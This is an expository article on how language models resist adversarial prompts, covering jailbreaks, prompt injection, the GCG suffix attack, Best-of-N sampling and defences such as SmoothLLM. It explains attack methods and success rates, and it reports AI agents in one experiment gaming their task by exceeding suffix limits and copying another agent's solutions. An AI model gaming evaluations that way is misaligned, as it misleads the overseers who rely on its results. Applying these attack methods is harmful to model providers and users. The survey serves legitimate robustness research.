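# How language models withstand adversarial prompts: reworded requests and exact strings

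## What adversarial prompts are and how robustness is defined

An adversarial prompt is an input written or computed to make a language model do what its developer trained it not to do, or fail at an ordinary task. Language models take their instructions as text, so anyone who can send text to a model can try to misdirect it. A robust model keeps behaving correctly when its input changes in ways that should make no difference. Some attacks reword a request while keeping its aim, and others leave the request as it is and add characters that mean nothing to a human reader.

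### Tokens, prediction and refusal

Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, each a word, part of a word or character that the model processes as one unit. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt word is split into several. Every token in the model's fixed vocabulary has a number, so the network receives a list of numbers. A typing error that a reader hardly notices can change several entries in that list.

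From the list the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the probability of a whole reply y₁, …, y_T to an input x as the product of these steps:

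p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

Chat services commonly pick the next token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. Early tokens also influence later ones, so a reply tends to keep refusing if it opens with an apology and to keep complying if it opens with agreement.

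A language model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and at that stage it will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further on example requests paired with the replies they want, which for dangerous requests are refusals, and on judgements of which of two replies is better. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until refusals become likely after requests that resemble the examples. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, that such training has to balance robustness against over-refusal. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive. Developers can also add newly found attacks to the training data. Both methods change the probability of a refusal but do not install a rule that the model checks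 before it answers, so a request unlike any of the examples may not trigger a refusal.

### Four kinds of attack

Suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant whose developer trained it never to give away the ending of a novel.

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt by which a user gets content or actions the model should refuse. For example, if an assistant should not reveal a book's ending, a customer who gets a summary of the last chapter by claiming to need it for proofreading has jailbroken the assistant. In a prompt injection, the instruction comes from a third party, who places it in text that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a customer might ask for a digest of readers' reviews, one of which includes a sentence telling any assistant to recommend the reviewer's own book. If the assistant obeys, the customer cannot tell why it recommended that book. *Evaluating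 and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for inserted instructions meant to override the original ones, even when they are in the user's own query.

A paraphrase attack keeps the aim of a request but changes its wording, tense, style or framing. For example, an assistant refuses to tell a customer how a novel ends but will discuss which characters could attend a reunion a year after the last page. An exact-string attack depends on a precise sequence of characters or tokens. In this case, the customer asks how the novel ends, adds a meaningless tail, such as the invented "violet ]] teaspoon 17 17", and gets the answer. If one character of the tail is missing, the assistant refuses again. A tail computed by an optimisation program is called an adversarial suffix.

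The four terms overlap because jailbreak and prompt injection describe who is attacking and through which channel, while paraphrase and exact string describe what the attack depends on. A jailbreak, for example, can depend on a paraphrase or an exact string.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another survey, describes a jailbreak in symbols. The attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T and sends T(P). A judge, the person or model that decides whether the attack succeeded, then compares the reply with P. The judge does not see T(P), because the transformation may have changed the request's form too much for anyone to match the reply to it.

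### Origins, 2013 to 2019

Research on adversarial inputs began with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a wrong label. The altered images looked the same to people. Many of them also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, which researchers call transfer. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 51% under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but 0% under the much fainter computed changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". A recent paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), studies the same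 phenomenon mathematically.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to each test paragraph a sentence that shared words with the question but did not answer it. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. People lost only 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for strings that would work on any input. Their program used a model's weights to estimate how each possible token swap would change the output, and kept the swaps that helped. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the sentence did follow. The strings also worked on models not used in the search.

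### Average and worst case

The noisy digits already contain the distinction on which most definitions of robustness rest. Let x be a request and S(x) the set of variants of x that a test permits, whether rewordings, misspellings or added strings. Let r(x′) be the result on a variant x′, for instance the probability that the model behaves correctly. Then:

- average robustness = the expected value of r(x′) when x′ comes at random from S(x)
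- worst-case robustness = the smallest value of r(x′) for any x′ in S(x)

If a model always refuses a dangerous request in 999 of 1,000 permitted wordings and always complies with the other one, its average robustness is 0.999 and its worst-case robustness is 0.

The gap is also wide for harmless requests. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each everyday request in a set and checked them by hand. They scored each reply by its estimated chance of beating a GPT-4 model's reply. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, averaged 29.18% over all eleven wordings, counting the original. It scored 9.38% on the worst wording of each request and 54.86% on the best. The true worst case is probably below 9.38%, since testing more wordings could lower the minimum but not raise it.

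Which of the two numbers matters depends on who chooses the wording. Ordinary users do not look for phrasings that fail, so the average describes their experience as a group fairly well, though it is less informative about any single answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that a rewording with the same meaning should produce the same output, and reports that models often fail to meet it even with natural rephrasings.

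In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) consider worst-case training overly conservative, because a few rare variants determine the result and performance on normal inputs suffers. They propose requiring correct behaviour on all but a small share ρ of the variants, and they tested the idea on image classifiers. This standard seems sensible where failures arise by accident. Against an attacker who is looking for failures, ρ only affects how many attempts are needed. If a share ρ of the variants fail, an attacker who draws variants at random needs 1/ρ draws on average to find one that does.

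Researchers usually cannot compute the worst case exactly. As Schwinn and colleagues explain, a successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, and a mathematical certificate would show that it is no worse than some limit. Certificates have not scaled to language models, so researchers have to rely on attacks, and an attack may fail only because the search was weak.

### Why "the same request" is hard to define

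For images, S(x) is easy to define. A picture is an array of numbers, so S(x) can include every picture x′ within a distance ε of the original, written ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. If ε is small enough, nobody can see the change, so the correct label stays the same.

The number of letters or words changed in a text does not show how much its meaning has changed. "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. "Nobody should cross yet" shares no words with "The bridge is not safe" but calls for the same behaviour. Jia and Liang added whole sentences because most edits to an existing sentence change its meaning, which makes reliable paraphrasing difficult.

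Maloyan sets out three ways of measuring distance between texts. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two token sequences of equal length differ. The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Both would call the two sentences about the bridge close neighbours. The third measure tries to capture meaning. A separate model E converts each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

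d(x, x′) = 1 − E(x)·E(x′) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(x′)‖)

The resulting number depends on the embedding model E, because embedding models differ in which texts they place close together, especially in specialised fields. Maloyan asks researchers either to use one fixed model or to show how the results change with another.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of S(x). In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two published attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms until a text classifier makes a mistake. They asked people whether the altered passages kept their meaning, and the average ratings for the two attacks were 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale where 4 meant "agree". When they kept one attack's search method but required closer similarity and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most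 of the apparent weakness had come from variants that a stricter S(x) excludes.

Jailbreaks enlarge the set S(x) further. Schwinn and colleagues point out that attackers of language models can send any text, with no limit on its distance from x. Only the attacker's aim stays fixed, so S(x) in effect becomes every prompt whose answer would give the attacker what was requested in x, a set nobody can list in advance.

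### Access, budgets and repeated tries

An attacker's access to the model affects how much of S(x) they can search. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute which changes to the input would help. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the replies. Grey-box access falls in between, as when a service also reveals token probabilities. These distinctions matter less when attacks transfer, because an attacker can compute a string on an open model and send it to a closed one. Attacks can also be static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning designed for or adjusted to the particular model or defence under test.

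The query budget is the number of times the attacker may query the model, and Hong and colleagues treat it as part of any security claim. Jia and Liang's reading tests show how much it can matter. On four models with an average F1 score of 75.7%, adding a distracting sentence chosen without querying the model lowered the score to about 43%. Trying a handful of candidate sentences and keeping the most damaging one lowered it to 31.3%. A search that could use thousands of queries and see the model's answer probabilities lowered it to 6.7%, but this search could also add ungrammatical strings of words, so its S(x) was larger too.

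Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, for which a judge decides that the attack worked. These two rates can differ widely. If an attacker tries each of 50 requests 100 times and succeeds exactly once on 25 of them, the rate is 50% by request but 0.5% by attempt.

Repetition drives them apart by simple arithmetic. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and so

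P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 1% and K = 100 this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success at 1% per try | At 0.1% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If each try is ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries, which matters little if trying again is easy and nobody is counting the tries.

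The formula can give the wrong answer when p is an average over many requests. An average of 1% may mean that every request gets through one time in a hundred, or that one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker has answers to about 63% of them in the first case and 1% in the second. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed this effect in Llama 2 chat models. Raising the temperature left the success rate of single replies near 20%, except at the highest settings, but increased the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries, because more requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one. The formula also assumes that tries are independent, so an adaptive attacker, who learns from each refusal, may do better than it predicts.

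Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a model to answer it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. None succeeded in their baseline test. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, a judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases counted at least one success for all 50 requests, and a judge that also rates how specific and convincing the answer is did so for 25. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, and how far either judge can be trusted is disputed.

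## Computed nonsense suffixes: the greedy coordinate gradient attack of 2023

Until mid-2023, people wrote most jailbreaks of chat models by hand. Automatic searches like the one Wallace and colleagues ran in 2019 had little success against models trained to refuse. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues reported a search that worked, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG computes an adversarial suffix, which was 20 tokens long in their tests.

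### A jailbreak as a minimisation problem

A search program needs a number to improve. One candidate is the probability of a complete harmful answer, but many different answers would serve the attacker equally well, and a suffix fitted to one answer would be useless for the next request. Zou and colleagues therefore aimed only at the opening of the reply. They chose a short sentence of agreement that repeats the request, expecting a model that has opened this way to carry on. If x is the whole input, suffix included, and y*₁, …, y*_H are the tokens of the chosen opening, the loss to minimise is

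L(x) = −log p(y*₁, …, y*_H | x)

The probability is the product of next-token probabilities from the previous section. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to open with the chosen words, 0.69 if the chance is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The opening repeats the request because, if the target were only a word of agreement, the search could succeed with a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke.

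Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even testing every way of changing one token in a given suffix would take 640,000 runs of the model. The gradient is a faster way to estimate the effects of these changes. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, so a program with access to the weights can calculate how the loss would change if the token in some position moved slightly towards any other token. A single calculation covers every position and every token in the vocabulary.

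The estimate is rough because replacing a token is too large a change for a gradient to predict accurately, so GCG uses it only to shortlist the 256 most promising replacements for each position. It then picks 512 swaps at random from these lists, runs the model to find the true loss for each, and starts the next round from the best one. After 500 rounds, it has tested about 256,000 strings. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way but chose one position per round before comparing swaps.

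The gradient may matter less than the name suggests. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG for prompt injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open model acting as an agent with tools such as email. The attack succeeded about 33% of the time when they replaced the gradient-based shortlists with random choices, compared with about 25% for the standard version. In that setting, at least, GCG's success seems to come mostly from testing many swaps and keeping the best.

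To get one suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 harmful requests, introducing each new request once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. To find a suffix that might transfer to other models, they also summed the losses of several models.

### Success rates in 2023

The first tests used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open models whose weights the researchers could read. All figures are shares of requests, except in the last row, where they are shares of harmful sentences that the model had to reproduce word for word.

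| Test | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate suffix for each of 100 requests | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix for 25 requests | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| The same suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |
| A separate string for each of 100 exact sentences | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |

On Llama 2, the shared suffix did better on new requests (84%) than suffixes computed for each request separately (56%). Over-fitting may be part of the reason. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, tested suffixes computed for one request on other requests. They worked 51.3% of the time overall, but those whose loss was still high, which the search would count as failures, worked 71.3% of the time. The paper hypothesises that a long search fits the suffix too closely to the words of one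 request.

The 2023 figures also depend on a lenient judge. Zou and colleagues define a success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which copied their procedure, reports that the judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, so even an incoherent reply could count as a success. HarmBench, a later benchmark, uses a trained classifier instead. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists HarmBench's success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat as 34.5% with a separate suffix for each request and 20.0% with a shared one. The drop from the 2023 figures of 56% and 84% is not all due to the judge, since HarmBench also uses different requests and keeps Llama 2's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The 70-billion-parameter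 version of Llama 2 was no more resistant, with a rate of 36.0%.

The suffixes' transfer to commercial services, whose weights the researchers could not see, drew the most attention. The researchers computed suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, and sent them to each service with 388 harmful requests.

| Model | No suffix | Best short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
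| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets several tries at each request. The PaLM 2 figures favor the attacker even more, because the researchers drew eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any of the eight succeeded. They also suspected that the GPT rates overstated how well such strings transfer in general, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, and strings computed on an imitation of a model tend to work on that model. Claude's chat service seemed to have a filter that stopped some requests before they reached the model.

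When GPT-3.5 still refused a request, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of the prompt, and this got the model to comply with nearly all of the remaining requests. The most successful version of this exact-string attack therefore relied partly on paraphrase. Before publishing, the group informed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. The success rates are for models from early 2023.

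### Why meaningless text works

Some suffixes are partly meaningful. Zou and colleagues started one search from a row of punctuation marks, and the resulting suffix contained a readable instruction to repeat the first sentence in an agreeing form. Most suffixes contain no such message, and researchers have explained their effect in three ways.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training may change little besides the first few tokens of an answer. They compared chat models with their base models, the same networks before they were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. That fell to 2.1% when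 the researchers made it begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot".

They then tried the reverse and started the chat models' replies with tokens from a harmful answer. As they supplied more of these tokens, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. The chat models' next-token probabilities also differed from those of the base models mostly in the first tokens of a harmful answer, which are the tokens GCG's loss targets. Qi and colleagues trace this pattern to the training data. People do not write examples in which an assistant begins to help with a crime and then stops, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written after another opening.

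If this account is right, training that reaches deeper into the reply should help. Qi and colleagues report that it often did when they trained models on replies that start harmfully and turn into refusals. A different training method, described in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), suppressed harmful continuations between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. The information a model needs to stop also seems to be available late in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless text more clearly as the text gets longer, when read at the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn.

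**A direction for refusal.** While a network processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the activation, and every layer of the network updates it. Arditi and colleagues averaged these lists over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of activations:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

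They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, choosing for each model the layer and token position that worked best. To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x), where r̂ is r scaled to length 1

The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the direction was removed everywhere. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied the same method to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

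On this account, an adversarial suffix works by keeping the refusal direction weak in the last tokens before the reply. Arditi and colleagues have strong evidence that a single direction controls refusal, since they both strengthened and suppressed it in many models. Their evidence about suffixes is much weaker because it comes from one suffix on one model with 1.8 billion parameters, and they call that part of their work preliminary.

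A language model's layers use attention to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. A few fixed template tokens separate the user's text from the reply, marking the end of one turn and the start of the next. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, computed 1,200 GCG suffixes, mainly studying Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, almost all previously successful jailbreaks failed. Blocking other routes had this effect only occasionally. They also copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

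Next they measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from the suffix. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other added texts, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more (a rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the later layers). Changing the attention also changed the results, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone. A search that rewarded attention to the suffix raised the share of requests an average suffix unlocked from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Weakening the strongest 1% of connections from the user's text to the template tokens cut GCG's success from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and lowered scores on tests of general ability by about two points at most. That last test used fixed attack strings, so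 an attacker who knew about the change might do better.

The three accounts are compatible and may describe stages of one process: the suffix outweighs the request's influence on the last tokens before the reply, the refusal direction stays weak there, and the model opens with agreement and goes on to comply. But the agreeing opening cannot be the whole explanation, because GCG suffixes still raised the success rate when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves. Even then, blocking the suffixes from influencing the template tokens made most of the attacks fail.

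The attention account is also incomplete. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) computed strings to place before the request. In successful attacks, most layers attended more to the request than to the string. The earlier layers attended more to the string in only some models.

### The dispute over transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested on 13 open models whether a string computed on one model would unlock most others, as the word "universal" in the 2023 paper's title had led many readers to expect. They repeated the search with the model combinations that Zou and colleagues had used and computed three strings for each. They counted only how far a string raised the success rate above the rate without one, and used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to judge the responses.

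On average, the strings did not raise the rate for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B, all of which their developers had trained on comparisons between better and worse replies. Models trained to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to attack. Strings computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa. Even strings computed on the larger model raised its rate by only 4 points on average.

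Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They do not claim that transferable strings are impossible, only that GCG does not find them reliably. They seem to be right, although their results may make Llama 2 look safer than it was, because they needed one string to work on 25 varied requests. HarmBench recorded a 28.0% success rate on the same 13-billion-parameter model when each request got its own suffix. Other researchers have also had trouble with GCG. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found it ineffective on both models it studied and took its suffixes from an existing collection.

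By 2026, in the one careful test of prompt injections, adversarial strings had almost stopped transferring to leading commercial models. Hofer and colleagues took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. A universal string succeeded in 36.0% of attempts on Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program scored each attempt by checking whether the agent had sent the email or moved the money, so lenient scoring cannot have inflated the figures. Ready-made jailbreak templates had similarly near-zero success in the 2026 tests of Claude models described in a later section.

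Some reports of failed transfer may nevertheless overstate the models' resistance, because the researchers tested each string in only one position. Eddoubi and colleagues tested strings both before and after the request, using five open models, 100 requests and GPT-4 as judge. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests in their original position, but for 73% when success in either position counted. A second try would be expected to raise the rate anyway, but only to about 42% if position made no difference and the tries were independent, so moving the string had an effect of its own. For suffixes tested on the model they were computed on, the gain was at most six percentage points.

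### What a small change does to the string

The program builds a suffix over hundreds of rounds, keeping tokens that work with the tokens around them, so changing one token may make the suffix fail. The same characters can also split into different tokens inside a longer prompt. Hofer and colleagues had to discard candidates for this reason (the next section returns to retokenization). Three defences from 2023 exploit either this fragility or the strings' odd appearance, and none requires knowledge of the particular suffix.

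The simplest is a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds too improbable. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × log p(x₁, …, x_n) )

A perplexity of 30 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 30 equally likely ones. Ordinary prose scores low, and a string of unrelated tokens can score in the thousands. Perplexity is calculated from the same loss that GCG uses, averaged per token and applied to the prompt instead of the reply. A low threshold produces false positives on program code, tables and badly misspelt questions, while a high one lets through a short suffix behind a long, ordinary request, because the request's predictable tokens bring down the average.

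Another defence is to have a language model paraphrase the input before the chat model reads it. A good paraphrase keeps the request but not the exact string, so the chat model sees a plain harmful request and can refuse. In harmless requests, however, paraphrasing may alter a quotation, a line of code or an important detail. *Baseline Defenses* was an early study of such filtering and preprocessing.

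In 2023, Alexander Robey and others proposed SmoothLLM, a defence based on their observation, as Meade and colleagues report it, that many attacks fail when individual characters change. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and sends them all to the model. If most of the replies are refusals, the user gets a refusal.

Suppose that a suffix has 20 characters, that changing any one of them breaks it, and that each character changes with probability 10%. The suffix survives in one copy with probability

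0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

With ten copies, the attack needs to survive in at least six to win the vote. If s is the chance of surviving in one copy, the probability of that is

Σ (from k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of ten. For s = 0.12 the sum is about 0.0004, or 0.04%. An attack that worked every time now works about once in 2,300 tries.

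The calculation assumes that characters change independently of each other, that every character of the suffix is essential, and that the model always complies when the suffix is intact and always refuses when it is not. The second of these matters most:

| Characters that must stay unchanged | Survives in one copy | Survives in at least 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 35% | 9% |
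| 5 | 59% | 61% |
| 1 | 90% | 99.8% |

If only five characters are essential, the vote gives the attacker a slightly better chance than a single altered copy would. Even with 20 essential characters, an attacker who sends the prompt 1,000 times has about a 35% chance of getting through at least once, if the service draws new random changes each time and nobody intervenes. The service also has to run the model ten times for each question, and harmless users get answers to misspelt versions of their questions.

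Readable attacks avoid the problem. A persuasive paragraph has normal perplexity, still makes sense with a few typing errors and may still work after another model rewrites it. Such attacks can also be stronger to begin with. Besides GCG, Hofer and colleagues tested a method in which GPT-5 writes an injection in plain language and revises it based on the target's response. Against Qwen3-4B, this method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 24.1% for GCG. Against GPT-5 itself, it succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but over repeated attempts it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. Unlike GCG, it needs no access to the target's weights.

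Adaptive attacks, which are designed around a specific defence, remove much of the remaining protection. An attacker who knows that a filter measures perplexity can look for strings that both work and read smoothly, and one who expects random changes can look for strings that still work after them. SecAlign is a different kind of defence, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the material it is working on. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested it on Llama-3-8B. Standard GCG had a 0% success rate when searching for one suffix that would work on any prompt, even with extra computing time. An adaptive attack reached 75.3% with one suffix and almost 100% when allowed five.

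### Searches designed by AI agents

By 2026 researchers had published more than 30 variations on GCG and similar searches. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group gave this collection to AI agents and asked for something better. The agents wrote search programs to compute attack strings, tested each program within a fixed amount of computation, read the results and tried again, often for a hundred rounds or more. Most runs used Claude Opus 4.6.

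One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that reads a message and decides whether it violates a safety policy. An attack succeeded if the model classified a dangerous request as safe. The agents developed their methods on a single request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method succeeded on 47.5% of these requests, and the methods from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

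The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection using a method related to the one just described. The attack had to make the model print one fixed, harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. The best earlier method, after extensive automatic tuning, succeeded in 82% of 50 cases, and the best agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. They had practised on three smaller, unrelated models, where the task was to make the model output sequences of random tokens. A search program can therefore work on a new model even when the strings it computed for earlier models do not, because it computes new strings for each target.

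Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings, and the few new ideas mainly concerned how to restart a search that had got stuck. Opus 4.6 did much better with access to the collection of earlier methods, reaching a loss of 0.12 in the random-token task, compared with 2.12 when it started from GCG alone with internet access. The agents also cheated at times. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began to improve its score by exceeding the permitted suffix length and reusing earlier winning strings, which did not help on requests it had not seen. An agent running GPT-5.5 looked up the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same computers, and the researchers rewound that run.

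The paper proposes that developers should not call a new defence robust until it has withstood attacks of this kind. That seems reasonable for open models, but both tests were white-box, so they do not contradict the near-zero transfer that Hofer and colleagues measured on closed ones. A better suffix adds little danger for an open chat model, because anyone who holds the weights can remove refusals directly. Arditi and colleagues did so by editing the weights of Qwen 14B, and HarmBench's judge then counted 84.3% of its answers as harmful, about the same as with GCG. The danger is greater when a company protects its service with an open safety classifier and leaves the weights unchanged. An attacker can then compute a string on a private copy and use it against the company's copy, so the string does not have to transfer between different models.

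## Small changes of spelling and tokenization: Best-of-N sampling and retokenized prompts

An attacker can add random typing errors to a prompt with almost none of the work needed to compute an adversarial suffix. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who keeps resending a forbidden request with its letters randomly altered will often get an answer eventually. An attacker can also leave every letter alone and change only how the text splits into tokens.

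### Best-of-N sampling

The attack program scrambles some of the letters in a request, switches capitals at random and replaces a few characters. A harmless question such as "How tall is a giraffe?" might become "hOw tlal Is a girbffe?", which a person can still read. The program sends the altered request, and a judge checks whether the model refused. If it did, the program tries a new random version, stopping at the first success or after N tries. It needs only black-box access and doesn't use the refusals to choose the next version.

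Hughes and colleagues sent altered versions of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, trying each request up to 10,000 times. They got answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o, 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% from Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose optional safety filter they had switched off. When they sent each request once and unaltered, the rates were 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 100 tries per request, the rates were already 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o. The 100-try run on GPT-4o cost $9. People reviewed every reply that the automatic judge had flagged, though they also counted incomplete answers as successes. All these models date from 2024.

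Randomly altering the request worked far better than sending it unaltered 500 times. On the strongest model from each of the three companies, the changes multiplied the success rate by between 3.5 and 22. But no particular change seems to be special. Hughes and colleagues found no clear relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request, and when they sent the successful prompts again, only about 30% of the replies were harmful. Best-of-N sampling therefore works by producing a wide spread of replies from which the attacker can pick a harmful one, rather than by finding an exact string that reliably produces harmful replies.

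*The Great Pretender* (2026) tests this kind of consistency by counting a request as broken only if all k tries succeed, rather than at least one. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of succeeding all ten times. The 97% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who wants a single answer.

*LIAR* (2024), which proposes a rival attack, points out that people can easily spot the altered prompts and that a perplexity filter can easily stop them. A service could also notice an account that sends thousands of near-copies of one request. SmoothLLM even uses random character changes as a defence, since they break computed suffixes.

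### Why success follows a power law

For many models, the share of requests answered within N tries, or ASR, roughly followed the curve

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The logarithm is natural. The parameter a sets the success rate for a single try, and b determines how quickly further tries raise it. Suppose a = 4.6 and b = 0.3. At N = 1, ASR is e^(−4.6), or about 1%. At N = 1,000, N^(−0.3) is 0.126, so −log(ASR) is 0.58 and ASR is about 56%. If every try at every request had an independent 1% chance of success, 1,000 tries would succeed on almost 100% of requests.

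The gap arises because it is much harder to get a model to comply with some requests than with others. In an invented set of 100 requests, 10 succeed on 8% of tries, 15 on 1%, 35 on 0.1% and 40 on 0.01%, for an average of about 1%.

| Tries per request | Every request at 1% | Invented mixture | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 23% | 31% |
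| 1,000 | almost 100% | 51% | 56% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 85% | 75% |

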